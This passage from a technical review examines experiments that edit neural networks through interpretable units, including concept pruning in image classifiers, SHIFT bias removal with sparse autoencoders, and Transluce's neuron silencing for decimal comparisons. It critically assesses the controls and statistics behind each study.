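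The rescaling matters because pruning a concept may not change the class score on its own. Suppose "table" has weights of 0.4 for "dog", 0.3 for "wood" and 0.3 for "legs". A picture of a table without a dog might have concept scores of 0, 1 and 1, so the class score is 0.6. Pruning "dog" leaves it at 0.6, because the "dog" term was already zero. Rescaling then raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, and the class score rises to 1.0. Without rescaling, pruning a positive weight raises the class score only if the concept's score is negative. With a "dog" score of −1, for instance, pruning would raise the class score from 0.2 to 0.6.

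But rescaling would also raise the "table" score of a wooden bed. Each scenario's accuracy is consistent with a count out of 50 or fewer images, so the accuracies seem to cover only the class whose context changed. On such a test, an edit that only made the model more likely to answer "table" would look like a success. Pruning and rescaling an unrelated concept of similar weight would have been a suitable control, but the paper does not report one for this experiment.

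### Letting people choose what to prune

In practice, nobody tells the editor which cue is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built nine new scenarios from MetaShift and asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to edit the models without being told the cue. In one scenario, every training picture of a keyboard contained a cat and the test pictures did not. In another, all the cars in the training pictures were in snow.

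For each scenario, participants saw the names of the five classes, the class to improve, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They were asked to remove concepts that might prevent the model from working well in the real world, with the suggestion that concepts unrelated to the class were good candidates. They saw no test images, and saw accuracy figures only after finishing all nine scenarios. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds.

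The researchers compared these edits with three alternatives. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same list of ten. Greedy pruning removed the same number, choosing at each step the concept whose removal most improved accuracy in the test setting. Fine-tuning retrained the model on images from the test setting.

| Edit | Class with the changed context | All five classes | Other four classes |
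|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0% | 80.3% | 84.8% |
| random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% | 84.7% |
| pruning by participants | 71.9% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| greedy pruning, with test knowledge | 74.0% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| fine-tuning, with test knowledge | 82.4% | 79.9% | 79.3% |

The first column gives the averages that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report. The second gives the average of their figures for the nine scenarios. The third is calculated from the other two, using the fact that each class has 50 test images.

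Participants gained 9.9 points on the target class, about half as much as fine-tuning and about four fifths as much as greedy pruning. They outperformed random pruning by 11.5 points. Random pruning is a well-matched control because it changes the same number of weights, drawn from the same ten leading to the same class. Participants differed from the random procedure only in having read the concept names, so the names must account for the difference. Even if the software also rescaled the remaining weights, which is not mentioned in the study's description, the comparison would still be fair if the random control was treated the same way.

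The edits changed average accuracy on the other four classes by less than 0.1 points, and the largest average loss in any scenario was 0.5 points. The edits therefore did more than make the model favour the target class, which would have lowered accuracy on the others. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other classes by 5.5 points and slightly reduced accuracy over all five. It did not always reduce the hybrid model's overall accuracy, however. On the keyboard task, for example, fine-tuning raised the hybrid's accuracy over all five classes from 76.4% to 86.0%, compared with 81.1% for the participants' edits.

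The size of the gain depended on the scenario. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7% on keyboards and from 62.0% to 77.7% on cars. It rose by only 2.7 points on paintings, which had always appeared with a lamp in training, and by 3.9 points on televisions, which had appeared with a fireplace. Greedy pruning gained only 5.5 and 6.3 points on these two classes, even though it used knowledge of the test data, so there was little to gain from pruning the ten listed concepts. Participants beat greedy pruning in three scenarios, which is possible because choosing the best concept at each step doesn't always lead to the best combination.

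The study's 270 edits were all made to the same nine models. More participants would make the average human choice more certain, but would not reduce the uncertainty from having only nine scenarios with 50 target images each. Treating the scenarios as the sample gives a gain of 10.0 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The average edit improved on both the unedited model and random pruning in all nine scenarios. If each scenario were equally likely to go either way, the two-sided probability of nine out of nine would be about 0.004. The scenarios are not quite independent, since two involve beds and three involve cats, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

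Individual participants were less consistent. All 30 raised average accuracy across the nine scenarios, and 26 raised it in at least six, but only eight raised it in every one. A person making a single edit therefore has a good chance of improving the model, but may not.

When the researchers removed a known spurious cue and rescaled, the hybrid model gained about 6 points, compared with more than 9 for the plain concept model. They attribute the smaller gain to information about the cue that remained in the unnamed path. In the user study, however, the hybrid gained 9.4 points, almost as much as the plain model. The two experiments used different networks and concept lists, so the unnamed path may have relied less on the cue in the user study.

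The scenarios and instructions made the participants' task easier. The cue was in every training picture of the target class, and participants knew which class had a problem. An engineer looking for faults in a deployed classifier would first have to find the affected class, and the cue might be in only some of its pictures.

### Ten weights in an ImageNet classifier

In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried the harder task of raising a large classifier's accuracy on ordinary images of the kind it had been trained on, with no artificial shortcut to remove.

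Their method builds the concept layer without human annotations. They use GPT-3, a language model, to list features, surroundings and broader categories for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. After filtering out long, duplicate and unsuitable concepts, they train one unit per concept to track CLIP's scores for how well that concept matches each image. They discard units that track the scores poorly, leaving 4,505 in their ImageNet model. Only 34,550 of the final classifier's roughly 4.5 million weights are nonzero. The model's accuracy is about 72%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

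People generally agreed with the units' labels. Three raters judged each label against the ten images that activated its unit most strongly. They accepted the label in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for automatically written labels of ordinary neurons. Like most checks on labels, this one covers only the strongest activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes by cause before deciding which to correct by editing. In some cases the dataset's label was wrong or ambiguous. In others the layer had no concept that could distinguish the correct class from the predicted one, or a concept unit responded to something absent from the picture. They made edits only for the remaining mistakes, where the concept scores looked right but the final weights led to the wrong answer.

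The editing rule has three steps:

1. Find a mistake of this kind.
2. Choose a concept that is strongly active on the image and relevant to the correct class, but not to the class that the model predicted.
3. Add Δw to the weight from that concept to the correct class, and subtract Δw from its weight to the predicted class.

The size of the change follows from the model's scores:

Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s)

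Here Δa is the predicted class's lead over the correct one, s is the concept's score on the image, and b is the lead the editor wants the correct class to have after the edit, usually between 0.2 and 2. Suppose the wrong class leads by 1.0, the concept scores 3.0 and the editor chooses b = 0.5. Then the weight change Δw is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The correct class gains 0.75 and the wrong class loses 0.75, so the correct class goes from trailing by 1.0 to leading by 0.5. A weight change of 0.25 is large, since the largest weights in the model are usually between 0.5 and 1.

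In one case, the model classified a hamper as a shopping basket. The researchers looked at the five most active concepts and learned from a short search that hampers are more often woven. They then strengthened the link from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and weakened the link from that concept to "shopping basket". They used the concept "a green color" to change another prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper".

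The formula guarantees the result for the image that prompted the edit, but the new weights apply to every image. The concept scores are standardised to average zero, so an image without the concept usually has a negative score. With Δw = 0.25, if a brown grasshopper scores −0.5 on "a green color", its lead over "cricket" falls by 0.25. The model may also start to classify green objects from a third class as grasshoppers. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend checking every edit on validation images.

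The researchers report five beneficial edits, which changed ten weights in total. Accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. The edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, a net gain of 21. They changed the weights of only ten classes, which have 500 validation images in total, so the researchers also express the gain as 4.2 points on those classes. This assumes that all the changed predictions were on images of those ten classes, but a higher score for "grasshopper" can change the prediction for an image of any class.

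Selection bias may inflate the gain. The description of the experiment indicates that Oikarinen and colleagues checked each edit on the validation set, reported the five that helped, and measured the total gain on the same images. A paired comparison of 38 against 17 gives p of about 0.006, but this does not correct for such selection.

Each edit was designed to correct one particular image. If these five images were in the validation set, five of the 38 corrections were certain in advance. Excluding them leaves 33 corrections and 17 new errors, a net gain of 16 (p = 0.033).

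Second, keeping only the edits that helped would produce a gain even if the editing rule were useless for other images. Suppose each edit changes ten other predictions, and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new error. About 38% of such edits will correct more predictions than they break, and those will add 3.3 correct predictions on average. Someone who tried about 13 useless edits could therefore expect to find five that looked beneficial, with a total net gain of about 16, the same as the observed gain after removing the five target images. The researchers do not say how many edits they tried, so we cannot tell whether the rule is useful or the gain came from selection alone. Scoring the five edits once on new images would settle the question.

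There is also no control for the choice of concept. The formula can correct the prediction for the target image using any concept with a positive score on that image, even one a person would consider irrelevant. One could test whether the concept's name mattered by applying the same formula to another active concept on the same image and counting the other predictions that change.

### Raising the right concepts on every image

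Shi and colleagues, in a June 2026 paper, report a much larger gain on ImageNet and do include a control for the concept names. Their CLIP-based classifier computes concept scores for the image and for each class name. It sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the image's score for each concept by the class's score for it, and adds the five largest products. The class's concept scores replace the final classifier's weights.

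The experiment changes the model's activations, not its weights. For each test image, it uses a list of the concepts present and adds the same amount, half of the 90th percentile of positive concept scores, to each of their scores. This can show whether the named units affect the answer in the expected direction. But it doesn't produce an edited model usable on new, unlabelled images, because it needs separate concept labels for every image.

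They ran it on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The image counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 50,000 | 5,790 |
| Accuracy before | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Errors corrected | 41.08% of 9,130 = 3,751 | 60.67% of 1,363 = 827 |
| Correct answers broken | 2.67% of 40,870 = 1,091 | 9.92% of 4,427 = 439 |
| Net gain in images | 2,660 | 388 |
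| Accuracy after | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Accuracy with misaligned labels | 81.08% | 53.54% |

On ImageNet, 2,660 of 50,000 images is 5.32 percentage points, which matches the rise in accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. The two percentages of changed answers can't be compared directly because they apply to groups of very different size. The intervention corrected a share of the wrong answers 15 times as large as the share of correct answers it broke. But there were more than four times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so it made about 3.4 corrections for every new error. Stronger interventions did substantially more damage.

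As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the link between concept labels and units. Each image kept the same number of raised concepts, and the overall concept frequencies stayed the same, but the raised units no longer matched the labels. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and by nearly 23 points on CUB, so raising arbitrary units does not help. Because raising the wrong concepts lowers accuracy, the gain from raising the right ones should be measured against the unedited model rather than the control. On CUB, that gain is 6.7 points, while the difference from the control is almost 30.

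The concept labels may explain much of the gain. Shi and colleagues produced them with an object detector, which searched each training image only for concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. The detector could not, for example, label a photograph of a hamper with a concept listed only for shopping baskets. If the researchers labelled the test images in the same way, as their analysis of the labels suggests, the intervention gives the classifier information about the correct answer.

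A diagnostic test in the same paper indicates how much this information could raise accuracy. The researchers removed every concept that the detector had not been asked about, without raising any others. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%. This 4.55-point gain came from knowing only which list of concepts belonged to the image's true class, and it is most of the 5.32 points that the intervention gained. The effect depends on how the model was trained. In a version that treated concepts outside the list as unknown instead of absent, the same removal lowered accuracy from 81.44% to 80.86%.

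The shuffled control cannot separate the two explanations, because shuffling destroys both the match with the picture and the information about the true class. A more informative control would raise the values of concepts from the true class's list that the detector tested for but did not detect. If accuracy rose almost as much as it does with detected concepts, most of the benefit would come from knowing the class. Another option is to have the detector test for the same concepts in every image.

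Shi and colleagues also describe a change that is closer to a weight edit. Their model called one picture a barbershop because it strongly linked that class to the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture contained no such sign. Setting that link to zero corrected the prediction. If kept, the change would apply to every picture, including those of real barbershops with signs. Shi and colleagues present only this one example and do not measure its effects on other pictures.

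### Experts who correct named coefficients

The same kind of edit is possible outside image classification. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build a small, separate decision model with named factors, such as "stable employment" and "positive credit history" for a loan application. The language model judges whether each factor is favourable, and a logistic regression turns these judgements into a probability. Each factor has a coefficient, and pairs of factors can have their own. In the loan example, setting the coefficient for credit history to zero raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

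Removing a factor's coefficients guarantees that the factor no longer contributes to the formula. Prompt instructions were far less reliable. When He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, it still affected their answers in every comparison. However, removing the coefficients does not guarantee a correct decision, even if the decision ignores credit history as requested.

To test whether such edits correct mistakes, the researchers took 100 cases that the decision model had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets covering stock movements, credit risk, common sense, planning and the order of events. Experts looked at the factors behind each decision and either set coefficients to zero or added missing factors. This corrected 38 of the 100 errors. For comparison, equivalent written feedback to a language model that reasoned step by step corrected 12.

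The difference between 38 and 12 is too large to be due to chance, and suggests that experts can express a correction more effectively by editing a coefficient than by writing an instruction. The comparison may be somewhat uneven, since the 100 cases were selected from the mistakes of the decision model, not those of the language model that received written feedback.

Testing an edit only on the model's errors cannot show a net gain in accuracy, because there are no correct answers for the edit to break. Each of these decisions has two possible outcomes, so any edit that changes a wrong answer makes it right. An edit that reversed every decision would correct all 100 cases, but on the whole task it would lower the average accuracy of the best version of the decision model from 78.6% to 21.4%.

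The share of correct answers that the edits would change is unknown. At 78.6% accuracy, correcting 38% of the errors adds 8.1 points, and breaking 10.3% of the correct answers would cancel that gain. That rate is not unusually high, since the intervention by Shi and colleagues broke 9.9% of the correct answers on CUB. Measuring it would require applying each expert's edit to all the other cases that use the same factors, such as the other loan applicants, and counting the decisions that change in each direction.

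## Human-chosen features removed from a biased profession classifier

Researchers can split a language model's activations into features after training and let a person choose which ones to remove, even though the model has no layer of named concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used this method, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions.

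The data are biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier that learned only gender would get every training example right. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (over 2 billion).

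They report three figures. Profession accuracy is the share of test biographies that the classifier gets right. Gender accuracy is the share of its answers that match the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

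### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. The number f, which is never negative, measures how active the feature is on this input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training reduces the error while penalising activity, so nearly every f is zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues used many more features than x has entries, 64 times as many for Pythia and eight times as many for Gemma. With this many features, concepts that share neurons through superposition may each get their own.

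Removing the first feature means subtracting f₁v₁ from x and leaving the rest, including the error, unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), reports that the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. Editing features can't remove any information about gender that the error contains.

### Ranking and reading the features

There are far too many features to read, so the researchers first ranked them by their effect on the classifier's loss, m, which measures its error. Measuring a feature's effect exactly would require running the model again with that feature at zero. Instead, they estimated all the effects from the slope of the loss:

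effect ≈ (0 − f) · ∂m/∂f

Suppose f is 2.0 and the slope is −0.3. Setting the feature to zero would then raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it for correct answers. The slope can change as f falls to zero, so they averaged it over ten points. They then added up each feature's effects over the words of each biography, averaged these totals across biographies, and kept the features above a threshold. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

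The ranking can't separate gender from profession, because both predict the training labels perfectly. The researchers therefore checked every feature on the list by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability it changed most. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set all of these irrelevant features to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with these features still removed.

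| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| human-chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| the same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
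| features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| concept-based classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

In Pythia, removing the chosen features raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points, which is 86% of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data. Because the four groups are equally large, average accuracy for each pair of groups can be calculated from the figures. It rose from 24.5% to 84.5% for male nurses and female professors, and fell from 99.3% to 92.5% for male professors and female nurses.

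The same edit worked less well in Gemma, where it closed only 30% of the gap and accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell by 22 points. Retraining then added 19 points, more than twice the gain from the removal. Retraining used no unbiased biographies, but it helped only because the removal had already made gender hard to use.

The concept-based classifier works like the concept layers in image models, but on the language model's representation of the text. It was 5.2 points less accurate than SHIFT without retraining in Pythia, but 14.2 points more accurate in Gemma.

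SHIFT ablates features in fairly small language models without changing the models' weights. Unlike a neuron, a feature has no output vector among the weights that an editor could set to zero. The editor therefore has to keep running part of the autoencoder alongside the model to calculate how much of v to subtract. The experiment also measures only the classifier's answers, so it does not show how the removal would affect text the language model writes.

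### What the human judgement contributed

Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gain. But this is a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given text. Removing 55 features chosen at random from the list of 67 would be a stricter test of the human choice, since that would almost certainly change the results.

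The readers removed 82% of the listed features in Pythia and 93% in Gemma, so their judgement only decided which 12 features to keep in Pythia and which 3 in Gemma. For comparison, Marks and colleagues removed the same number of features from the same list, but chose them by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Profession accuracy with the readers' choices was the same in Pythia and 4.8 points lower in Gemma. Marks and colleagues conclude that the readers picked the best features to remove, or nearly the best.

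That comparison is a weaker test than it looks because the two sets of features must largely overlap. Any two sets of 55 features chosen from 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 chosen from 46 share at least 40. The remaining differences can still matter. In Pythia, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with the human choice and 62.9% with the other. Removing every feature on the list and retraining would show how much reading the features added.

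The researchers interpreted the features themselves, and they knew that gender was the problem. They intend SHIFT for cases where nobody knows the spurious cue in advance, which was the situation of the volunteers who pruned the image classifiers. They also acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

Better features can make the same procedure more effective. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with specialised autoencoders designed to capture rare concepts. Without retraining, using these instead of standard autoencoders raised profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the two kinds of autoencoder differed by at most half a percentage point on all three measures.

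### A language model as the reader

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human reader with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was given the five texts that most activated each feature and the five words the feature most promoted, and rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession.

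The model's ratings agreed moderately with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Agreement could be lower on new features, because the researchers had refined the prompt by studying disagreements on 60 examples they had labelled themselves. The model also tended to give a 0 to features that were related to a concept. When the model misses a link to profession, SHIFT removes a feature that the classifier needs. To reduce such errors, the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

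They scored each autoencoder by the share of the accuracy gap that the removal closed:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with ideal training − accuracy before)

Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at r = 0.81, so the filter had limited influence on which autoencoders did well. The correlation doesn't show whether the filter improved accuracy. The researchers also tested a faster method that needs no reader and selects features by their effect on a classifier trained to predict gender. But this method requires gender labels, which SHIFT was meant to do without.

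*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of test, named Spurious Correlation Removal, among its benchmarks for autoencoders. On the test's scale, the original SHIFT results are 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.17 for a widely used Gemma autoencoder when removing ten features, and 0.35 when removing 500. Chanin's figures come from one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues removed features from many layers.

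Chanin advises against using the benchmark to judge autoencoders. With 500 features removed, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, and with ten removed it fell for two of the four tested. On artificial data with known true features, removing many features gave scores negatively correlated with the autoencoder's real quality. Successfully removing a bias is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses, though this does not undermine the accuracy gains from SHIFT.

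### Why the neuron version failed

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them, so there is no accuracy figure for neurons that people chose by meaning. Instead, they picked the 55 neurons in Pythia and 43 in Gemma that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced data, and held them at their average values.

This method had an advantage over the human readers, who never saw the balanced data, but it raised profession accuracy by only 13.6 points in Pythia, about half as much as removing features. In Gemma it lowered profession accuracy by 2.6 points and worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in recognising gender are also useful for recognising profession.

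Two choices may have put neurons at a disadvantage. Because a feature usually spans many neurons, removing 55 neurons may be a much smaller edit than removing 55 features. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of a layer's output, rather than a hidden unit with its own activation function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 times fewer hidden units than output coordinates to trace how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to subjects. With a better ranking method, about 200 hidden units were enough, and they described the process as compactly as autoencoder features. A fairer neuron baseline for SHIFT would use hidden units and vary how many the editor removes.

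### Erasing facts by feature and by neuron

Later comparisons did use hidden units (neurons). *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared them with features on factual knowledge in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Removing the features most active after the feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% in both models, while removing neurons lowered it by about 45%. The researchers removed a feature by replacing the activation with a reconstruction that lacked it. Unless they corrected for reconstruction errors, those errors may have caused some of the drop.

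The features were also easier to describe. When a language model predicted each unit's activations from a description, its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of about 0.6 for features and 0.13 to 0.18 for neurons. The low score for neurons may be partly due to the method, since Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons scored far higher on a similar test.

Chen and colleagues then taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and tried to erase them by editing weights. The neuron method set the output vectors of selected neurons to zero. Their own method, FeatureErase, used the autoencoder to find the neurons most strongly involved in a feature, and set only some of those neurons' output weights to zero. The published formula uses the same index for the feature and for the row of the weight matrix, so it is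 unclear how the method chooses the individual weights.

| Outcome after erasure | 2B: features | 2B: neurons | 9B: features | 9B: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails to answer the private question | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| fails to answer a reworded version | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| correctly answers unrelated questions | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

FeatureErase did better on all three measures. Its effect on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, was also about a third as large. The edited models still got at least a third of the unrelated questions wrong, although some of these may have been wrong before the edit.

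The results for neurons are surprisingly poor. After the neuron edit, the smaller model could still answer three quarters of the reworded private questions, but it got four fifths of the unrelated questions wrong. The edit may have been badly tuned, so the comparison could overstate the advantage of features. The comparison also doesn't test labels, because neither method chose its units by their descriptions. The neuron method selected units that mattered for the answer, and the feature method selected units that activated strongly.

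### Four ways to add an emotion

Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, tried to make models write with more of a given emotion, such as anger or happiness. They compared four methods:

- Neuron editing finds neurons by the attribution method of Dai and colleagues and multiplies their activations by a constant.
- Fine-tuning retrains only the matrix that contains the neurons' output vectors.
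- The autoencoder method forces one feature to a fixed activation.
- A steering vector is the average difference between activations on texts with and without the emotion, which the researchers add to the model's activations as it writes.

GPT-4 rated the emotional intensity of the text before and after each edit. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded, averaged over six emotions.

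| Model and layer | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning | Autoencoder feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 37.9% | 38.9% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 34.5% | 25.6% | 97.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 46.6% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 45.8% | 33.5% | – | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 45.3% | 26.1% | – | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 48.3% | 26.6% | 95.6% | 47.3% |

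The autoencoder method was the most successful wherever the researchers found features for all six emotions. In the other three cases they found features for at most one emotion, while steering vectors, which don't need a named unit, succeeded almost every time. Neuron editing never reached a 50% success rate. If success means a higher rating than before, random changes to the text could succeed nearly half the time, so these figures are no evidence that neuron editing controlled the emotion.

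The way the researchers chose features favoured the autoencoder method. They forced candidate features to a very high activation and labelled each one with the word the model then repeated, such as "anger anger anger". So the chosen features were already known to push the output towards the emotion. The researchers did not test the neurons this way, and a unit's readable label is often a poor predictor of how well it can steer the output.

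Han and colleagues also calculated which neurons would have to change to reproduce each edit. In layer 30 of Llama, the neurons for the autoencoder and steering methods overlapped by 66%, while those for the autoencoder method and neuron editing overlapped by only 0.4%. The 66% overlap is hard to interpret because the calculation for both of those methods divides the required change by the neuron's current activation, so it tends to select nearly inactive neurons.

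A smaller test examined whether the edits conveyed anger or only made the word more likely. The prompt described a morning that starts with a favourite breakfast. Neuron editing made the word "anger" about 7 times as likely, but synonyms such as "rage" and "fury" only 1.8 times as likely. The text stayed cheerful, although the word "happy" disappeared. The autoencoder edit raised the probability of "anger" about 1,100-fold and that of the synonyms 220-fold, but it was a much stronger edit. The steering vector is a better comparison because its effect on "anger" was close to that of neuron editing. It made both "anger" and the synonyms about 9 times as likely. This supports Han and colleagues' view that their neurons captured a word pattern rather than the emotion, though only for one emotion and one prompt.

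## Silencing Bible-verse neurons to fix number comparisons

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their measured influence on the output. Monitor, an interface that the research organisation Transluce released in October 2024, instead lets people choose neurons by their machine-written descriptions. In one demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor grouped the active neurons by description, and a user switched off groups such as "Bible verses". Transluce reports that this raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points.

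Bible-verse neurons could plausibly contribute to the error because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a Bible, so a model that treats 9.11 and 9.8 as verse references might take 9.11 to be larger.

### From a wrong answer to a group of neurons

The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe every neuron in advance. Monitor uses the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.
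2. Attribute the answer to neurons, by estimating how much each neuron's activation contributed to it.
3. Cluster the neurons whose descriptions have similar meanings.
4. Choose a cluster that seems to have no business in the task.
5. Switch it off and ask the question again.

The first two steps don't fully match because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, neurons with high attribution can have activations below the range their descriptions cover. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" might also respond moderately to many other numbers with a dot or colon, including 9.8 and 9.11.

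The fourth step relies on the user's judgement, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation afterwards. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's launch letter, a user describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The user found clusters about currency and Indian cities, guessed that the model was reading "Rs" as rupees, and suppressed them. The model then correctly answered two. This is one question with no control, so we can't tell whether the rupee neurons caused the mistake or whether suppressing some other cluster would have worked as well.

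### How to read the 21 points

A gain this large is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. On a test of at least 100 questions, a paired comparison would give p below 0.05 even if the intervention changed nearly every answer. But a large gain can also come from a change, unrelated to the Bible, in how the model tends to answer.

In the pair 9.8 and 9.11, the larger number has fewer digits, so a model that always picked the shorter number would get every pair of this type right. If silencing a cluster only made the model favour shorter numbers, accuracy would rise on these pairs and fall on pairs like 9.8 and 9.85. A fair test needs equal numbers of both types, with each pair shown in both orders. It also needs a matched random control, because a model that does worse than chance on a two-way question can become more accurate after almost any disturbance that makes its answers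 more random. Without these checks, we can't rule out either explanation for the 21-point figure.

Monitor changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights as they are, so the correction disappears when the user resets the interface. An editor could make it permanent by setting the output vectors of the same neurons to zero, which is equivalent to holding the neurons at zero on every input. This would disable them in every conversation, including those about the Bible. Before accepting the edit, the editor would have to measure how well the model quotes and locates verses and how well it performs unrelated tasks.

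Llama's neurons have separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, so "Bible verses" may apply to only one sign. An activation intervention can silence a neuron for that sign alone, whereas zeroing its output vector silences it for both.

### Rival explanations of the same mistake

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to how models split text into tokens. They often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens would judge 9.11 to be larger because 11 is more than 9. If this explanation is right, Bible verses are at most one of several kinds of text in which that comparison gives the right order. Software versions are another, since version 9.11 comes after 9.8.

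In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same Llama model's mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 depended on the format of the prompt. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time in its chat format, but always right in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". The numbers were the same in all three, so the way the tokenizer splits them can hardly be the whole explanation. Any accuracy gain from silencing neurons may also depend on the format, because accuracy can't improve where the model is already always right.

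Sandoval then copied parts of the computation from the successful format into the failing one. Copying the output of layer 10's attention heads corrected the answer, but copying the output of its feed-forward neurons did not. Copying in the other direction, from the failing format into the successful one, produced the mistake. In an earlier attempt, he had noticed that formatting tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the successful one, but changing that proportion had no effect on the answer. The difference therefore accompanied the mistake without causing it, which could also be true of the active Bible neurons.

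The evidence for this repair is weak. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the trials repeat one question at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word, so they amount to little more than a single observation. He tested four other pairs. The model got three of them right in both formats, and the repair failed on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11. In all five pairs the larger number has fewer decimal places, so a correct answer could reflect a preference for short numbers rather than better comparison. The paper also claims that any eight even-numbered heads are enough and that odd-numbered heads never help, which would be surprising because the architecture treats odd and even heads the same.

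The attention explanation and the Bible-verse explanation could both be right. The output of the attention heads in layer 10 feeds into neurons in later layers, so copying that output might work by lowering the activations of the Bible-verse neurons. One could test this by checking whether those activations fall after the copying, and whether forcing them back to their old values brings back the mistake.

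### One neuron that favours capitals

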